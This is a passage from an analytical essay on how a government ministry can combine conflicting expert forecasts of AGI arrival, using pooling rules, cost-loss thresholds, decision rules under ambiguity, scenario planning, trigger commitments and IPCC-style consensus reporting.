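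The official gets a different answer by averaging the years in which the communities reach a given probability, instead of averaging the probabilities themselves. The communities reach 25% in late 2030, at the start of 2041 and in 2049, for an average of 2040. The averaged probabilities reach 25% six years earlier, in 2034. Averaging dates also puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at 17.5%, compared with 30% when averaging probabilities. It smooths out the early peak in the timeline, which is the part an emergency planner most needs to see.

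Dates also have no upper limit, so a few gigantic answers can distort an average. Adamczewski reports that the mean answer for when there would be a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 784,000 years for this reason, while the median was 70. Someone who thinks AGI may never arrive can't give a date for the higher probabilities. Satopää and Ungar (2015) write in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average fails to combine the forecasters' separate information, whether they are forecasting probabilities or quantities such as dates.

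Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same timeline whether you apply it to years or to probabilities, but he had very little confidence that it was an improvement. He couldn't apply geometric pooling because many researchers had answered 0% or 100%. Capping the extreme answers avoids this problem, but the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cap.

Another problem with the rules that multiply odds is that the chance of AGI by 2035 can change when the official also asks about later years. The table shows what happens if the official multiplies the communities' probabilities for each period, takes the cube root for the geometric rule, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

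| Periods in the question | Average | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035, or not | 30% | 26% | 4% |
| By 2035, 2036–2065, later or never | 30% | 26% | 13% |
| All five periods | 30% | 27% | 35% |

The forecasts for 2035 are the same in every row. Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge that their rule's result depends on the number of possibilities, because its neutral starting point is one half for two possibilities, a third for three and a fifth for five. The geometric figure hardly changes here, but the pooled probabilities can fail to add up to 100% if the official pools each period separately and doesn't rescale. In the forum post's example, three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric rule gives each outcome 32.5%, so the total falls short of 100%.

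For timelines, averaging the probabilities is the safest of these rules. It works with forecasts of 0%, 100% and "never", gives probabilities that always add up, and preserves both peaks. It may be a little less accurate than the geometric mean on single questions, but the two results differ by only four percentage points for the three communities.

### How far the answer depends on the method

The official can now vary the weights and the rules together. In the last two columns, the official extremizes the geometric figure with a power of 1.5, away from 50% in the first and away from 10% in the second.

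| Weights (company, academic, superforecaster) | Average | Geometric | Extremized from 50% | Extremized from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30% | 26% | 17% | 38% |
| Equal, after correcting two forecasts for bias | 28% | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| 3 : 2 : 2, for the better record | 34% | 30% | 22% | 46% |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 38% | 33% | 26% | 51% |
| 1 : 2 : 2 | 24% | 21% | 12% | 28% |
| 4 : 1 : 1, the double count | 45% | 42% | 38% | 65% |

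Extremizing moves the answer by at least four points in every row, and usually by much more, but it depends on a power and a starting point that nobody can check. Without extremizing or the double count, the answers range from 21% to 38%. The choice between averaging and geometric pooling matters less than how much the official trusts company staff.

A ministry will often want one number anyway, because it has to weigh the cost of a policy against the chance of needing it. The equal-weight average of 30% is reasonable for that. The average would also be 30% if all three communities agreed on that figure, but the two situations call for different plans. If one of the three communities is right, learning which one would move the official's forecast to 60%, 20% or 10%, an average shift of 20 points. That information would have no value if they all agreed. The single number also leaves out the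 early peak in the timeline.

One alternative is to keep a range. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) surveys methods for combining people's opinions into imprecise probabilities, which here could mean reporting "10% to 60%". This shows the disagreement, but a single adviser who said 99% could stretch the range, and the range alone doesn't show that two of the three communities are near the bottom.

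Others describe the disagreement in words. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters, puts some weight on each, and concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer. This is accurate, but it gives a budget office little to plan with. Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the timeline instead of a single median year. For the three communities, those points could be a 30% chance by 2035 and a 75% chance by 2065.

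A ministry could fit all of this into a short note: "Company staff say 60% by 2035, academics say 20%, and superforecasters say 10%. The equal-weight average is 30% by 2035 and 75% by 2065. Other defensible weights and rules give 21% to 38% by 2035." A minister who trusts company staff less than the official who wrote the note can then recalculate the average with different weights.

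## Making decisions while the disagreement lasts

A minister who reads that three communities put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 60%, 20% and 10% doesn't always need to know which is right. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if AGI arrives by then. Without the measure, the ministry loses *p* × *L* on average, where *p* is the probability of AGI by 2035. The measure is therefore worth taking when *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*.

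Suppose the loss is 100 arbitrary units. The official is considering an emergency law on unemployment payments, a payment system and fund large enough for mass redundancies, and a plan to move the whole training budget out of office professions.

| Measure | Cost | Probability needed | Company staff (60%) | Academics (20%) | Superforecasters (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency law | 5 | 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
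| Payment system | 28 | 28% | Yes | No | No |
| Moving the training budget | 65 | 65% | No | No | No |

The emergency law is justified under every forecast, so the ministry should draft it and leave the argument about dates to others. None of the forecasts justifies moving the training budget, so the official can drop that proposal and note that it would need a probability above 65%.

Only the decision about the payment system depends on who is right, and the two ways of pooling the forecasts favor different choices. The average of the three forecasts is 30%, which favors building the system, and the geometric figure is 26%, which favors not building it. The choice of pooling rule matters less than this suggests, because the better option is ahead by only 2 units under either figure. A wrong decision could be far worse than that. If company staff are right, going without the system is 32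 units worse than building it, and if the superforecasters are right, building it wastes 18 units. The official would do better to look for a cheaper design, or for evidence about which community to believe, than to refine the average.

The test assumes that the measure prevents the whole loss. If the emergency law prevented only a third of it, the probability needed would rise from 5% to 15%, and the superforecasters would vote against the law. Advisers may also disagree about *L*, like the economists who expected little change in employment even from rapid AI progress. The official should therefore ask each adviser for both a probability and an estimate of *L*.

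### Acting on the pooled probability

The simplest way to decide when experts disagree is to combine their probabilities into one and take the option with the best average result. *Climate Change Assessments*, a paper on how scientific findings can guide climate policy, quotes the philosopher John Broome's advice to "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". A ministry that makes hundreds of unrelated decisions this way will do well overall if its probabilities are roughly right. But its decisions about AGI are closely related, so if AGI comes early, everything the ministry postponed will go wrong at about the same time.

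The main objection is that the rule doesn't account for how well founded a probability is. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) compares two patients. The doctor's best guess is that each has a two-thirds chance of having a disease that calls for invasive treatment, but the first patient's tests all support that figure, while the second's contradict each other. If the doctor maximizes expected value, both patients must get the same recommendation, but Hill thinks it could be reasonable to be more cautious with the second. The official's 30% resembles the second patient's diagnosis because it is an average of conflicting forecasts.

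### Planning around the worst forecast

The official could also keep all three forecasts and apply a cautious rule called maximin expected utility. This means evaluating each option under the forecast that is worst for it, then choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The payment system costs 28 under every forecast. Going without it costs 60 under the company staff's forecast, so the rule favors building it.

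This rule is easy to apply but arguably too cautious, since it ignores everything except the worst case. The official would pay up to 60 for the system even if the academics and superforecasters both lowered their forecasts to zero. A milder version takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With the official's numbers, it favours building the system if the worst case gets more than 36% of the weight, but the official can't get that weight from the forecasts.

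Under a different rule, the committee can choose one option over another only if every member prefers it. It would then approve the emergency law but reach no verdict on the payment system, the one measure the official needed help with.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, objects to working with a set of probabilities at all. He argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities, because anyone who doesn't can choose badly over a sequence of bets. Suppose the official's ministry is offered two contracts. The first pays it 12 if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035 and costs it 10 if it has. The second pays it 12 if AGI has arrived by then and costs it 10 if it hasn't. The first loses 1.2 on average by the company staff's forecast, and the second loses 7.8 by the superforecasters'. A ministry that applied maximin to each offer separately would refuse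 both, although signing both guarantees a profit of 2.

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people without exact probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. For example, a ministry that knows both contracts are coming can consider them as a package. The practical lesson is to review AGI measures together, because two that look too risky separately may protect against each other's failures.

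### Requiring more confidence when more is at stake

Hill proposes that the more a decision matters, the more confident you should be in a belief before you let it influence the decision. Someone might get on a bus without a ticket on a rough guess that inspectors are rare. *Climate Change Assessments* contrasts this with building a nuclear plant near a town. If the plant's benefits and dangers were both 100,000 times those of the free ride, expected value and maximin would treat the two decisions the same way, but it seems reasonable to be more careful about the plant.

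To apply the idea, the decision-maker arranges probabilities in nested sets, with the best estimate in the smallest. Each larger set adds less plausible probabilities, so the decision-maker can be more confident that it contains the right one. Hill compares the sets to a scientific community, with its leading members at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers. The higher the stakes, the larger the set the decision-maker should use. The philosopher Richard Bradley has also developed this approach.

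The official could use 30% for small decisions, the range of defensible pooled figures (21–38%) for medium ones, and the full range (10–60%) for the largest. This applies the unanimity rule at each level, but also takes into account the size of the stakes. A pilot in one town and a national scheme might have the same ratio of cost to loss but very different stakes.

| Cost, if the loss is 100 | Low stakes (30%) | Medium stakes (21–38%) | High stakes (10–60%) |
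|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Act | Act | Act |
| 15 | Act | Act | No verdict |
| 28 | Act | No verdict | No verdict |
| 65 | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

Hill offers a family of rules, and a serious difficulty is that higher stakes can have opposite effects under different ones. They make it harder to approve anything under unanimity, but make the ministry readier to insure itself under maximin. It would then refuse a measure costing 35 when the stakes are low, because 30 is less than 35, but approve one with the same ratio when the stakes are high, because 60 is more than 35. Reaching no verdict is also risky in practice, because the ministry would usually do nothing, and doing nothing has high stakes too.

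An advantage of Hill's approach is that the experts say which probabilities belong in which set, while the minister decides how much caution the stakes deserve. The minister would have to decide this before seeing the forecasts, or they could choose the level of caution that gives the answer they want.

### Confidence levels in climate reports

Climate policy has more experience with reporting confidence than with making decisions by a formal rule. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, attaches two labels to many of its findings. The first stands for a range of probabilities; "likely", for example, means at least 66%. The second rates the authors' confidence in that range on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

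Climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 2013, for example, the IPCC had high confidence that it was likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, but only medium confidence that it was very unlikely to exceed 6°C. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, quotes the 2021 update, in which the likely range had narrowed to 2.5–4°C with high confidence, but confidence in the upper limit, now 5°C, was still only medium. The experts were least sure about the upper end, which matters most to anyone building flood defences.

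*Climate Change Assessments* shows a problem with reports that give a probability range at only one confidence level. In 2013, the IPCC found with medium confidence that exceeding 6°C was "very unlikely", meaning a probability of 0–10%. In an invented set of forecasts that fits the 2013 findings, the range at high confidence is 0–20%. Someone with a lot at stake needs the wider range but can't work it out from what the IPCC published. A panel on AGI could avoid this by giving a range for each confidence level. It wouldn't need to put a number on confidence, because Hill's method only requires the levels to be ranked.

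### Finding a plan that works in every scenario

Robust planning means looking for a plan with tolerable results in every future the ministry takes seriously, without using probabilities. Suppose the official designs a smaller payment system that costs 10 and reduces the loss from 100 to 40.

| Plan | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 | Average at 60% | Average at 30% | Average at 26% | Average at 10% |
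|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 26 | 10 |
| Smaller system | 50 | 10 | 34 | 22 | 20 | 14 |
| Full system | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

The smaller system costs at most 22 more than whichever plan turns out best, compared with 28 for the full system and 72 for doing nothing. It also has the lowest average cost at any probability between about 17% and 45%. That range includes every defensible pooled figure, so the official no longer has to choose between 30% and 26%.

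Governments already plan this way. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British departments five scenarios for testing their policies. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, to "Take-Off", in which it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. A labour ministry would find the middle of the list most useful, because AI has the same abilities in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", but people keep working alongside it in the first and lose their jobs on a large scale in the second.

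Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States take a similar approach. It would try to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. They present this as an alternative to winning the race or slowing it down.

A ministry can't work out from scenarios alone how much to spend preparing for each one. The Government Office for Science deliberately gives no likelihoods, and a department that prepared equally for all five futures would be acting as if they were equally likely. Judgments about likelihood also affect which scenarios are included in the first place. For the original set in 2023, the office started with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes and removed those that looked implausible or incoherent. Experts then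 voted on a shortlist of 13.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the US research organisation RAND, answers that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing how likely it is. That is a good reason to have a plan, but to decide how much to spend on it, the official still has to ask how likely the scenario would need to be to justify the spending, which is the threshold test again.

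### Whether governments should use probabilities of catastrophe

Some critics think governments shouldn't use probability estimates of AI existential risk in their decisions at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes its citizens an explanation when it restricts what they may do, for example by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download. A probability can serve as that explanation only if it has support, and they look for support in three places.

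Forecasters can estimate some risks from past cases, as insurers do when they predict car accidents, but human extinction by AI resembles nothing that has happened. They can estimate others from theory. Nobody has observed a huge asteroid hitting the Earth, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they know how the frequency of impacts changes with size. No such theory exists for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and their judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures barely distinguishable from zero.

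Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't show that these numbers are reliable. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet reliably showing that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

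They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects because people can check them, and because preparing for economic disruption needs less justification than restricting development. Most of a labour ministry's decisions involve such preparation. They still warn that the meaning of a forecast depends on how its terms are defined. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it meant little because the question was about exam performance.

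The essay concludes that governments shouldn't restrict AI development, and should prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the essay can also say that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

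A government that refuses to use probabilities still acts as if it had assigned one. If it rejects a measure that costs 0.1% as much as a catastrophe would, it is acting as if the measure has less than a 0.1% chance of preventing one. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that they are asking what a government can justify to people who disagree, and that it can't justify anything with an implied probability either. Their argument is strong against letting one contested estimate decide a costly and coercive policy, but much weaker against cheap measures that pass the threshold test at every credible estimate.

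Another reader raised a problem that affects both sides. Policy depends on how much a measure changes the risk, and a single overall probability doesn't show this. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the forecast risk of extinction from an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop deflecting them. RAND's report makes a similar point about forecasts in general and recommends asking conditional questions, such as how a projected date would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy.

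In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a writer who is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor still sympathizes with them. The writer compares science to a court, which excludes even informative rumours because everyone has biases, and expects that governments that relaxed such rules would sooner ban vaccines than pass thoughtful AI safety laws. But following the rules is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and the IPCC's first assessment came 94 years later. The writer thinks there is a serious chance that the same caution about AI will get us killed, but hopes that researchers can agree on enough in time, since AI systems now provide so much to test.

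### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A ministry can prepare for both early and late arrival of transformative AI at once. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recommends this to anyone working on AI. Transformative AI here means roughly AI that could double the pace of scientific progress and take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Ord's median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away.

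He warns against two mistakes he considers common in government. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't, because it's also credible that it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty goes away, which he thinks is unlikely before AI transforms the world.

Ord also defends slow projects. A book has an effect about five years after its author starts planning it. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. He wrote this in the spring of 2026, before several forecasters moved their forecasts much earlier. For someone who now sees a 60% chance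 of transformative AI within five years, the book keeps only 40% of its value.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied that he agreed with many of Ord's points but still thought most people should concentrate on early arrival. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argued that if it comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and plans can be more specific because less will have changed. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to remain more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would if AI comes early.

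Both arguments fit into a small calculation. Suppose a ministry divides its AGI budget between projects that help only if AGI comes by 2035 and projects that help only if it comes later, and each doubling of spending on either kind adds the same amount of benefit. The best share for early arrival is then

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of AGI by 2035 and *m* is how many times more valuable early projects are, if needed, than late ones.

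| Probability of AGI by 2035 | Equally valuable | Early projects twice as valuable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% of the budget | 18% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |

A ministry that believes the 30% average and shares Greenblatt's view of the projects' value would spend nearly half its budget on preparing for early arrival. That money might fund an emergency payment scheme and monthly tracking of redundancies, while the rest goes to reforming professional qualifications. The formula always recommends spending something on both kinds of project, partly because it assumes that the first pound spent is extremely valuable. Real projects have a minimum size, so a small department might have to choose one kind.

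Ord and Greenblatt disagree mainly about specialists who already work on AI risk. Ord suspects they may be betting too heavily on AGI arriving early, but he strongly recommends that governments do more to prepare for that possibility. Both would therefore advise a ministry whose plans all assume AGI will arrive around 2050 to prepare more for an earlier date.

### Waiting for evidence

Waiting may reduce the uncertainty, though Ord is right that it won't remove it. Suppose the official still has to decide on the full payment system, considers the three communities equally credible, and will learn in a year which one is right. The ministry would then build the system only if the company staff turned out to be right. The ministry's average cost would be (28 + 20 + 10)/3, or about 19, compared with 28 for building the system today. The information is therefore worth almost 9 units, far more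 than the 2 units that depended on the pooling rule.

That calculation assumes that the system works just as well if the ministry starts a year later. Every 10% of the protection lost to the delay adds 2 units to the average cost of waiting, so building today is better if the delay would lose more than about 43% of the protection. Real evidence is also never this clear, and waiting for a result is worthwhile only if it could change the decision.

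A trigger commitment is a decision in advance to act when a named result appears. A good crux makes a natural trigger, since the parties have already said that it would change their minds. RAND's report suggests that planners should revise their assumptions about late arrival if AI completes software projects that take several weeks or substantially automates more than half of AI research. It also suggests that workforce policy can respond to effects already visible in the labour market, such as job losses and changes in productivity.

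For a labour ministry, such signals could come too late. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI completes about half the time grew from around 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Suppose office jobs begin to disappear quickly once AI can do month-long tasks (160 working hours), and a payment system takes 18 months to build. At that pace, task length would double six times during those 18 months, so the ministry would have to start building when AI could do tasks 1/64 as long, or two and a half hours. AI passed that length around the middle of 2025. If the ministry waited until AI could do two-week tasks, it would have about three months to build the system.

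The later trigger could still work if adoption is slow. If companies take another two years to reorganise around the new systems, the ministry has 27 months after all. An adviser's view of how fast employers will adopt AI can therefore matter more to the choice of trigger than when that adviser expects AGI.

The ministry could also split the spending, paying 5 now for legislation and software and the other 23 only if the company staff turn out to be right. The average cost would then be 5 + (23 + 20 + 10)/3, or about 23. Waiting would cost less than this if delay did no harm, but more if an unprepared ministry would lose more than about 17% of the protection.

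Someone must also be able to confirm that a trigger has been met. Only the AI companies can see how much of their research AI has automated, and they may not want to publish it. METR's assessment of Anthropic needed the company's cooperation. Benchmarks are public, but according to RAND's report, the leading ones often stop being informative within two years because AI systems reach the top scores. A ministry could name several signals, act when any two appear, and check them every quarter, since RAND's report describes annual reviews as too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. It should also write down what would make it stand down, such as none of the signals appearing by 2030, so that its commitments don't all lead towards more spending.

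### How official bodies handle expert disagreement

Most official bodies seek agreement on what AI can do now without committing to a single forecast. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, collects evidence for governments. The Government Office for Science uses the report's 2026 edition to describe present abilities, including passing professional exams in law and medicine and outperforming PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions. It uses scenarios to consider future developments. The OECD also uses scenarios, which range from a plateau to accelerating progress through 2030. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) reports that the OECD considers current evidence insufficient to rule any of them out.

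Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, thinks nobody has the job of helping researchers reach agreement. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report had 96 expert authors and the backing of 30 countries, but its purpose was to summarise evidence and identify existing agreement. He proposes that NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, take on this role through a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of members' opinions.

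His model is the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a panel selects authors from a range of disciplines and countries. The authors argue until they reach a reasoned agreement, rather than voting. Where they can't agree, the report may describe the competing interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

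NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, but Bommasani believes it could manage this with rules on conflicts of interest. Because AI researchers may be too divided to agree on broad questions, he would start with narrower ones, such as which tests of AI systems are reliable enough to use in law. Agreement on those would help the official choose triggers, even if nobody agreed on a date. Pace is another problem, since the IPCC has published only six full assessments in 37 years. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI, partly inspired by the IPCC.

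Bommasani also reports a criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus can exclude or play down extreme possibilities, because its authors find it easiest to agree on numerical estimates of expected outcomes. This matters for AGI because experts disagree most about AI's extreme possibilities.

In the IPCC's vocabulary, "unlikely" means a probability of 0–33%, so a panel of company staff, academics and superforecasters whose forecasts average 30% could agree on the sentence "AGI by 2035 is unlikely (low confidence)". The sentence would be defensible, but a minister reading it would not learn that one of the three groups thinks AGI more likely than not. Nor could the minister tell whether to build the payment system, because "unlikely" covers probabilities both above and below 28%. The panel could prevent this by printing each group's figure beside the agreed sentence, with the dissenters'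 reasons in their own words.
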